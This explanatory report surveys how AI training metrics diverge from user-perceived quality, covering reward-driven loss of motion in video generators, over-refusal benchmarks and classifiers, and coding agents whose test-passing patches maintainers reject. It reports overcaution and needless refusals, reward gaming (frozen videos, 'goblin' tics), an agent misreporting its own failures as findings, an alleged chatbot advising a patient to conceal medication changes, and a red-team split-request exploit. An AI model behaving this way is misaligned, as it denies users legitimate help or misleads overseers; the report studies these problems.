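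Kim and colleagues measured variety among eight pictures for each of 100 prompts. If every picture became glossier, those eight could still differ as much as before, so the test could miss the shared look that DivGenBench is designed to detect. They also measured variety only over the first 800 training steps, although their listed settings run to 5,000. Leaving the generator unchanged may well protect variety, because the add-on can only select from pictures the generator could already make.

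This study measured variety only with software, so it is unknown whether people would see as much variety as before. In *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, a survey of this kind of training, Yan and Cheng (2026) warn that automatic evaluators may share assumptions with the rewards used in training. Scores on both can then improve without users being any happier.

### Videos that barely move

Viewers quickly notice when a dog's collar changes colour halfway through a clip, so developers of video generators measure consistency between frames. One method turns each frame into a vector of features and calculates the cosine similarity between frames. Another estimates how objects move from one frame to the next, shifts the first frame's pixels to match, and measures how much the result differs from the second frame (the warping error). A frozen clip gets the best possible score on both, because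 identical frames have a similarity of 1 and a warping error of practically zero.

*Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) tests this by removing motion from AI-edited clips in stages, without changing their length. The researchers held every second frame, then every fourth, and finally repeated the first frame throughout. Average similarity rose from 0.869 to 0.919, 0.950 and then 1.000, while warping error fell from 33.20 to 23.39, 16.08 and then 0.03.

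Learned judges were not a reliable safeguard. VideoReward, a reward model that scores motion quality separately, gave the frozen clips a higher motion score (−0.13) than the originals (−0.65). On one of the two sets of clips, a judge that interprets both images and text gave the frozen versions lower scores. But its average scores for the originals and the mildly held versions were similar, so it might not stop a generator from gradually reducing the motion in its videos.

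Video generators learn to produce less motion when they train on such scores. *Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation* (2026) describes training a small video model with a reward for keeping subjects the same over short stretches of a clip. The model's motion score fell from 92 to 85, and picture quality fell too. A reward for consistency over the whole clip preserved motion but worsened one of the short-range measures. Combining the two rewards improved consistency and kept the other scores at or above their original level.

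*GeoFlow* (2026) addresses this by treating the background separately from moving subjects. A reward for keeping everything in the scene recognisable, used alone, gave better consistency scores than the full method but much less motion. The full method adds a check that the background moves as a rigid scene should when the camera moves, which leaves people and animals freer to move on their own. *WorldAlign* (2026) goes further and excludes moving subjects from its test of whether the scene stays fixed. Used alone, this test still led to static videos, perhaps because a still camera causes few errors. Adding a reward for camera movement reduced the problem.

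In these experiments, software measured the loss of motion, and viewers were not asked whether they minded. Someone who requests a video of a mountain lake may want a still shot, but a video of a running dog needs movement.

Benchmarks can at least reveal a loss of motion when they score it separately from stability. *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) splits video quality into 16 dimensions and reports that its automatic scores agree well with human preferences collected for each one. Four of the dimensions reward stability: consistent subjects, consistent backgrounds, smooth motion and a lack of flicker. A fifth, dynamic degree, measures how much the clips move, so a frozen clip scores well on the first four but badly on this one.

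The separate score helps only if developers look at it on its own. Papers often report a total across all 16 dimensions, as *Dynamic-in-Few-Step* (2026) does. Suppose a developer takes a simple average of the five dimensions above. If the four stability scores each rise from 95 to 97 while dynamic degree falls from 92 to 85, the average rises from 94.4 to 94.6. Freezing the clips completely would lower it to 80, so a developer who checks only the average would notice frozen clips but could miss sluggish ones.

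Rewarding dynamic degree more heavily could cause the opposite problem, because it measures how much movement a video contains, not whether the movement makes sense. A shaking camera could raise the score as easily as a running dog. Developers who train on this metric would still need viewers to judge whether the movement fits the request.

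## What does optimising for safety cost in perceived quality?

OpenAI acknowledged in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that an earlier ChatGPT model, GPT-5.2 Instant, sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, or seemed "overly cautious or preachy". As an example of what its next model would fix, OpenAI published GPT-5.2 Instant's response to a request for help with the trajectory of a long-distance arrow. The model began by refusing to help with hitting a real target, though it offered to use made-up numbers or write a simulation for a story.

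### Where needless caution comes from

Early chat models often refused harmless requests because of a single word. Besides the Llama 2 case, Lambert describes Claude 2.1 refusing to explain how to "kill" all the Python processes on a server. Developers had trained these models to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, and a word that often appears in dangerous requests is an easy clue to learn.

The training reward can make needless refusals more common. Suppose it deducts 1 point for a harmful answer and nothing for a needless refusal. Refusing is then the best choice even if the chance of harm is only one in a thousand. If it also deducts 0.05 points for a needless refusal, answering is better whenever the chance of harm is below about 4.8 per cent.

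Stock warnings and hedging can come from the reward model. Lambert and Calandra argue that reward models overvalue some unhelpful phrases, such as safety warnings, and that reinforcement learning exploits this. Raters may rightly prefer a warning in an answer about mixing medicines, but a reward model that has learned to favour warnings in general will also reward one in an answer about archery. A model may pick up a preachy tone in the same way, or by imitating refusals that lecture the user. Llama 2's reply about the Linux process, for example, included the claim that terminating "any process or life form" was wrong.

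Some caution comes from outside the model. The system prompt may include instructions to be cautious, and many products use classifiers, which are separate models that check requests and answers and block some of them.

### Tests of over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing requests that a model should answer. XSTest, the first benchmark devoted to it, has 250 hand-written prompts that are safe but resemble unsafe ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that OR-Bench extended the idea to 80,000 prompts and found that, among 32 models, the safer ones tended to refuse more harmless requests. This correlation suggests a trade-off between safety and answering harmless requests, but it doesn't show that any particular model had to refuse harmless requests to be safe.

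Recent models rarely refuse harmless requests in tests of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports results for harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages. The model refused none of them without a system prompt and 0.34 per cent with the system prompt used on the Claude website. Its predecessor, Fable 5, refused 0.01 and 0.59 per cent respectively.

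Many users of Fable 5 had a different experience, because these tests leave out the classifiers that Anthropic runs in its products. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. At the launch in June, Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. But according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions. A model can therefore have an over-refusal score close to zero while a biologist who uses the product gets almost no answers from it.

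AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, can also be too cautious to act. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether they go ahead or hold back. Across 30 configurations, agents held back in 28.1 per cent of cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in 1.0 per cent of cases where they should have held back. The benchmark has 51 scenarios about needless refusal and 25 about rash action, so these rates don't describe ordinary work.

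### Why most refusals can be wrong

Even a low error rate can make most refusals wrong, because harmful requests are rare. If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and a system refuses 95 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the rest, it refuses on average 9.5 harmful requests and 49.5 legitimate ones, so 84 per cent of its refusals are wrong.

Catching every harmful request would only lower the share of refusals that are wrong to 83 per cent. Refusing 0.5 per cent of harmless requests instead of 5 per cent would lower it to 34 per cent. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, 98 per cent of the original system's refusals would be wrong.

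The overall rate also doesn't show who gets refused. Suppose nurses and biologists send 60 of the 990 harmless requests and receive 45 of the wrong refusals. Three quarters of their requests are then wrongly refused, although the overall rate is still 5 per cent.

None of this proves that the system is too cautious. It makes about 5.2 wrong refusals for every right one, so it does better than a system that answers everything if a harmful answer does more than 5.2 times as much damage as a needless refusal. A rude limerick probably doesn't do that much damage, but instructions for making a biological weapon could easily do millions of times as much as a needless refusal.

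### Judging the answer instead of the request

After refusal training, whether a model answers a request can depend on how it is worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3 in which two prompts asked for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition from a distance. The model answered the neutrally worded prompt in full and refused the blunter one.

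For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe-completion training, which scores the answer. One grader rates its safety, s, from 0 for a severe violation of policy to 1 for full compliance. Another rates its helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1, and gives credit for clear explanations and safe alternatives. The reward is

r = h × s.

Suppose a full answer to a risky question has h = 0.9 and s = 0.1, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general overview has h = 0.6 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0.09, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the overview.

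OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. The old policy ruled out any request that came too close to seeking "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the model should consider whether its answer would make harm materially easier, so it can give a broad overview to someone who asks how car thieves work. It should still refuse people who say they intend harm.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Both versions answered each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT four times, and another model graded the answers. Safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear, but changed safety little when the intent was clearly benign or malicious. On a scale from 1 to 4, helpfulness rose slightly for benign and unclear prompts and by more than a point for malicious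 ones.

The large gain on malicious prompts is partly due to the helpfulness scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1, safety advice 2 and useful alternatives 3, so a more informative refusal counts as more helpful. The gain on plainly harmless requests was small, perhaps because models trained the older way already answered most of them.

Human reviewers also compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without knowing which was which. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion answers as safe, compared with 87 per cent of the others. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the other answer more helpful in 30 per cent, with the rest tied. The reviewers judged answers to other people's requests, so the study doesn't show how satisfied the original users would have been.

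Failures also became less serious. Graders rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers to biology prompts as moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

Safe completions can also be given to people who don't need them. The archery answer, which came from a successor to GPT-5, looks like an example. A count of refusals might miss it, because the model did eventually supply the equations. Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models on protein-design requests and classed 30.2 per cent of all responses as refusals and another 15.8 per cent as partial compliance. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a related method that leaves the refusal boundary in place but steers refusals towards explanations and alternatives. That may improve the tone, but someone whose harmless request is refused still doesn't get an answer.

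### What developers changed in 2026

In March, OpenAI said that GPT-5.3 Instant "significantly reduces unnecessary refusals" and moralises less before answering, but its announcement gave no refusal rates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the safety measures as largely the same as before. If the new model handles harmful requests equally well, the extra moralising in the old model's answers did not make it safer.

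In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic explains that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. The classifier's "safety margin" meant that it also blocked requests that were very likely harmless. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85 per cent in its tests. The product still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

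### Should users' annoyance set the threshold?

Some argue that users' annoyance reflects a real loss. Weidener and colleagues point out that when a researcher uses a language model to run a chain of tools, a refusal at any step stops the whole chain. Users can also switch to another model. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Users who switch may end up with weaker safeguards, since Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one of 75 attempts to get help with clearly harmful biology requests.

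But users often can't tell whether a poor answer comes from a deliberately limited skill, overcaution or an ordinary mistake. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports complaints that Claude was sabotaging machine-learning research. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company degrades such answers when users ask for them, but said it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training.

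The other position is that some refusals are right even though users dislike them. The person at risk may be a stranger who never rates the answer, or a user who welcomes it at the time. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) describes a lawsuit by the parents of Bowen Wan. They allege that GPT-4o planned how she could come off her epilepsy medication over 25 days and advised her to keep this from her doctors. She later died. If these unproven allegations are true, her satisfaction during those conversations would not have shown whether the model should have helped. An A/B test is also unlikely to include the rare catastrophe that a biology classifier is meant to prevent.

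Both positions are partly right because each concerns a different effect of refusals. Ratings from people with legitimate requests help to measure how much users lose from needless refusals, but not how much harm the right refusals prevent. A developer can use satisfaction ratings to choose between two systems that block the same harmful requests, but deciding how readily a system should refuse also requires an estimate of the harm prevented.

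### A real trade-off or a badly drawn boundary?

Making one system stricter usually reduces harmful answers and increases needless refusals, but a different system may do better on both measures. Anthropic's results for four models show both patterns. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful requests for which the answer did not help cause harm.

| Model | Harmless responses, no system prompt (%) | Over-refusal, no system prompt (%) | Harmless responses, website prompt (%) | Over-refusal, website prompt (%) |
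|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67 | 0 | 99.53 | 0.34 |
| Fable 5 | 96.94 | 0.01 | 99.54 | 0.59 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34 | 0.09 | 98.54 | 0.47 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67 | 0.59 | 99.20 | 1.54 |

The website's system prompt made every model's answers safer but also made needless refusals more common. With or without the prompt, Fable 5 gave safer answers than Sonnet 5 and made fewer needless refusals, so Sonnet 5's extra refusals did not come with safer answers. Newer models don't always improve on both measures. Anthropic found that, in its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

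The harmless response rate is itself a proxy. Much of Fable 5.1's lower score without a system prompt came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to give an injection dose but described how to inject more safely. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted many such answers as failures, although a public health worker might approve of them.

RefusalBench varies the danger of protein-design requests while keeping the task constant. Each of its 47 sets contains three similar requests with different targets: an ordinary human protein (benign), a protein from a dangerous microbe (borderline), and a toxin or protein from the most tightly controlled group (dual-use). Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 clearly harmful requests. For each of six of the 19 models, the table shows the percentage of responses that were refusals.

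| Model | Benign | Dual-use | Clearly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 87.7 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8 | 17.0 | 96.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 81.7 | 100 |

Opus 4.7 refused benign requests more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, but refused dual-use and clearly harmful requests no more often. Grok 4.20 refused every clearly harmful request and hardly any benign ones. Weidener and colleagues rank models by Youden's J, the dual-use refusal rate minus the benign refusal rate, which is 0.79 for Grok and 0.23 for Opus 4.7. This measure treats every dual-use refusal as correct, although those requests had a legitimate research context. Gemini's J is only 0.13, but someone who thinks researchers should get help with such work might prefer Gemini.

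These results are good evidence that the boundaries are badly drawn for openly worded requests. They are weaker evidence about disguised requests, which are one of Anthropic's reasons for a safety margin. When the security firm Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, its testers split attacks into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four sessions eventually produced a working exploit, all with help from a weaker second model. Safety and helpfulness do conflict when a harmful request looks exactly like a harmless one, because any rule based on the request alone must allow both or refuse both.

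More information about users can ease the trade-off between safety and perceived quality. Anthropic now gives vetted life scientists access to models with more permissive biology safeguards, because verifying where people work can help it distinguish between two people who ask the same question.

It is harder to tell whether the August classifier for Fable 5 was better or just more lenient. Anthropic checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but did not publish how many it missed. Anthropic could find out by running the old and new classifiers on the same harmless, openly harmful and disguised harmful requests, with thresholds set so that both block the same share of harmless ones. If the new classifier then misses fewer harmful requests, including disguised ones, it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones better than the old one did.

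## Do outputs that pass tests satisfy the people who must use them again?

Of the internal metrics, test results should be the most likely to match what users need, because a computer can check in seconds whether code works, while deciding whether a refusal was right can take a long argument about harm. But the people who maintain an open-source project also have to understand, extend and repair code long after its author has moved on.

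### How tests score a change

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 500 problems that people reported in 12 open-source projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code, or patch. The patch must then pass two sets of tests, which Epoch AI, a research group, describes in its review of the benchmark. Fail-to-Pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, while Pass-to-Pass tests passed before and should still pass.

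Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks are incorrect, ambiguous or impossible. OpenAI warns that a valid solution may fail the tests from the original fix, because those tests were written to check one particular change.

Tests can also be too lenient, since they check what the code does and not how it is written. Maintainers want code that others can read, with documentation and tests of its own. They also want a change to follow the project's conventions and touch only what it needs to.

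In an example from its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked an agent for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji made up of several characters. The human developer's version calls an existing function to count the visible characters. The agent wrote its own counting function, then added a check for a count of zero. But that function always returns at least one, even for an empty text, so the check never does anything. No test can fail because of the check, but anyone who edits the code later has to work out what the check is for.

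### What maintainers would accept

The emoji function was one of 18 tasks that METR took from two large, mature projects. The agent, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, never saw the tests. It passed them 38 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and judged that none was fit to merge without further work. The table shows how many had each fault.

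| Fault | Failed the tests (11 changes) | Passed the tests (4 changes) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Faults outside the core function were about as common in changes that passed as in changes that failed. But four passing changes are a small sample. Even if half of all passing changes were fit to merge, a sample of four would contain none about one time in 16. METR estimated that the four needed 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours a typical task had taken the original developer.

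METR's own staff made those judgements, so METR (2026) asked project maintainers to judge the changes in a larger study. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest reviewed 296 changes by five models, of which 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests. They also reviewed 47 changes that human developers had written for the same set of problems, and were not aware which changes came from people. The projects had originally merged all 47, but the maintainers would have merged only 68 per cent of them.

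Reviewers rejected about a third of the changes that had previously been accepted, so METR adjusted for this noise by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted would get 50 per cent. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below test scores on average.

The unadjusted figures are starker. Of the five models' 475 attempts, 56 per cent passed the tests. The merge rate was on average 35 percentage points lower than the pass rate, which implies that maintainers would have merged about 21 per cent of all attempts, or 37 per cent of those that passed. The latter rate is a little over half the rate for human changes. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. A check of 31 such changes, covering 27 problems, found that the tests had rejected a valid solution for only one problem.

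Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to solve the problem. The last two are ordinary bugs that the tests missed, so better tests would close part of the gap. The mix of reasons also differed between models, and most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the fault that had affected every passing change in 2025. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better. METR found weak signs that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but they mostly disappeared when it counted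 only models that led the field when released.

### Why reusable work looks generic

Many of the requests maintainers make are for consistency. The project behind the emoji function declares variables in an old-fashioned way and puts spaces inside its brackets, and contributors are expected to do the same even if they dislike it. Consistency lets a maintainer who knows the pattern go straight to the part that is new, and it lets software that collects documentation find it in the same place every time.

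The −log(p) formula behind cross-entropy helps to explain this, because it also measures how much information a token gives a reader who expected it with probability p. A token that the reader was 99 per cent sure of scores only 0.01. In a standard format, the headings, order and stock phrases score close to zero, so the reader can concentrate on the content. But if the whole text scores close to zero, the reader could almost have written it without help.

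Work can follow a convention without being generic, however. A newspaper's charts share a style that makes them easy for colleagues to update and distinguishes them from other newspapers' charts. If a model uses the same default style for every newspaper, colleagues have to rework its charts before reusing them, and no one can tell which newspaper they came from.

The conflict is real when the wording has to be standard. A law firm wants the same confidentiality clause in every contract because its lawyers know how courts read it and can quickly spot any change. But the firm's letter to a prospective client would be worse if it sounded like its competitors' letters. The firm can standardise the clause and still vary its letters, whereas a developer who rewards standard phrasing in all documents will make the letters worse while improving the contracts.

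### Tasks from a real workplace

Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work in a series called the Epoch Automation Reports. For the October 2026 edition, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

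In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch could hand over the task only if a model scored 100 per cent. At 65 per cent, someone still has to find and fix each mistake, and Epoch would reject or send back work of that standard from an employee.

An average score also hides how rarely a whole piece of work is acceptable. If a report has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 90 per cent of the time, its average score is 90 per cent, but only 35 per cent of its reports meet all ten. If it meets each requirement about 93 per cent of the time, about half of its reports do. Real requirements are not independent, but the arithmetic suggests why a model's usefulness can lag far behind its score and then catch up quickly as the score rises.

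The missing requirements also tended to be the harder ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22 per cent of runs gave no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style, but made a chart too crowded to read easily. Epoch's designer made a simple one from the same brief.

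Hong and colleagues dropped one basic chart task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This is sensible, but it means the average covers only work that models can't yet do reliably, so it will understate their progress.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on another six models. None met the standard for employees, including the two in the title, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had just announced Fable 5.2's record score of 174. Hong's results come from one small organisation with its own tastes, but satisfying an employer's tastes is part of an employee's job.

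### Research that the original authors rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a longer task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked an author of each original paper to review the result as a conference submission. The questions concerned the personas that language models adopt, and how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments.

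The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments, repairing crashed machines and producing complete papers. The reviewers were impressed by the surveys of earlier work but scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticised poorly motivated experiments and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and one called the writing "dense and heavily hedged".

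Most of the damage to the projects came early. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after tests too small to show whether the ideas would work, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A single script reproduced every result, which is more than many researchers provide, but the code was scattered across folders instead of organised into clear components that someone else could reuse.

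The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, had their own answers to the questions, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Any of these could have made them harsher. However, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways in a run on one of the questions. Two papers can't show how often agents fail at research, and newer models have since surpassed both models.

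### Missing ability or the wrong reward?

Training on checkable scores could explain why agents are better at passing tests than at satisfying maintainers, because a program can supply millions of test results as rewards, while nobody can collect maintainers' opinions at that scale. METR raised this possibility in 2025, and its later figures fit it. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of 95 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, yet GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality, so models with similar test scores can differ in what the tests leave out. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, similarly blame heavy reinforcement learning and poor fine-tuning data for making OpenAI's newest models unpleasant to work with, but they offer no experiment to support this.

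The other explanation is that judgement is harder than coding and models will acquire it later. Models have quickly improved at work that no program can check. The Remote Labor Index measures how often people judge an agent's work on a real freelance project to be at least as good as a paid professional's. The best result was 2.5 per cent when the index appeared, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts Fable 5 at 15.8 per cent. Such a rise would be surprising if training on checkable scores did not improve other qualities. But the newer models also had better tools, and their developers may have started to reward qualities that only people or LLM judges can assess.

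None of these studies can separate the two explanations, because they all compare finished models whose training differs in many undisclosed ways. A developer could try to separate them by training two copies of one model for the same length of time, one on test results alone and the other on test results and maintainers' ratings. If maintainers accepted more of the second model's changes at the same test score, the reward would be at least part of the cause. If they didn't, the model might lack the ability, or the ratings might be too few or too noisy for it to learn from.

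A third possibility is that the models could already do better if someone told them what was wrong. This is easier to test because it needs no training. It is also more plausible for code than for research. METR's agents got no review at all, and a reminder to write documentation is easy to follow. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues got many rounds of criticism from AI reviewers, including some of the objections that later led to the papers' rejection. They added caveats and narrowed their claims but kept the flawed experiments.

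## How have developers missed the gap, and how did they find it?

Users, not evaluations, first drew attention to most of the quality problems that Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged between August 2025 and November 2026. The causes varied, and some were unrelated to model training.

### Three bugs behind Claude (September 2025)

In early August 2025, some users reported that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. At first, the company could not distinguish these reports from the usual complaints, and it began investigating only in late August, when they had become more frequent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problem to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

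The first bug sent some short requests to servers meant for very long ones. From 5 August it affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem worse, and two days later it peaked at 16 per cent of requests. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so one user could get a string of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

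Average accuracy can barely show a fault like this. If a misrouted request were 10 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer, misrouting 0.8 per cent of requests would lower average accuracy by 0.08 points, less than the usual variation between two runs of the same benchmark. Even in the worst hour, the average would fall by only 1.6 points, while accuracy for a user stuck on the wrong server would fall by the full 10.

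The second bug gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, so a few answers in English contained Thai or Chinese characters. The third could remove the most probable token before the software chose one. Suppose a model has to continue "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.96, "the" 0.03 and "a" 0.01. Without "Paris", the software rescales the other two, and "the" gets 0.75. Whether this bug appeared depended on unrelated conditions, such as whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden it until August, when Anthropic removed the workaround because its engineers thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

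Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company also admitted relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic fixed the bugs, developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and promised to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve customers.

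### Writing that lost out to coding (January 2026)

OpenAI promoted GPT-5.2 as its most capable model series yet for professional work, and the announcement focused on spreadsheets, presentations and code. Users found GPT-5.2's prose "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had recommended for writing in February 2025. When someone raised this at a meeting with developers, Sam Altman answered, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI "Screwed Up" GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with "limited bandwidth" it sometimes neglected other things. He still thought the priority had been right, and hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5.

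Some complaints went beyond style. Wilkins's *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT* quotes a review by the data scientist Mehul Gupta, who noticed a "flatter tone" and also found that the model forgot details and contradicted itself when working through contracts and other messy documents.

Altman knows where OpenAI's effort went, so his explanation is some evidence of the cause. But he gave no scores for writing before and after, and his remarks don't make clear whether training on code made the prose worse or the company merely did too little to improve it. If the training made the prose worse, adding some good writing to the data might not be enough to fix it.

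### The goblins (April 2026)

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar with them, and the company began checking the chatbot's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increase did not seem alarming, because no evaluation scores had fallen sharply and a single "little goblin" in an answer could be charming.

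GPT-5.4 produced even more of them. This time OpenAI looked at where they came from and found a cluster among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. Per response, it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. To explain the rest, OpenAI audited its rewards. Its coding agent, Codex, compared answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage a nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with the creature words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

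That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, so OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread to answers given without it. Reusing answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning can reinforce such a habit. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics.

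The audit is good evidence that the reward favoured answers with goblins in them, but weaker evidence that it favoured the word itself, because an answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout. OpenAI could test this by replacing only "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again. The 76.2 per cent figure also doesn't measure how large the advantage was.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. Staff who tried it in Codex noticed immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit in Codex.

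### Three changes to Claude Code (April 2026)

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for much of March and April 2026 that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons in Claude Code from high to medium, because on high it sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Internal evaluations showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, which seemed a worthwhile trade-off. Users said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people left it on medium, and on 7 April the company restored the high default. In this case the evaluations had correctly shown a decline, but Anthropic underestimated how much users would mind.

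The second change came on 26 March, when Anthropic tried to save money for users who returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude no longer had a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and it began to repeat itself. The bug got past human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find it. The company later had two of its models review the same code changes. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was given the surrounding code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

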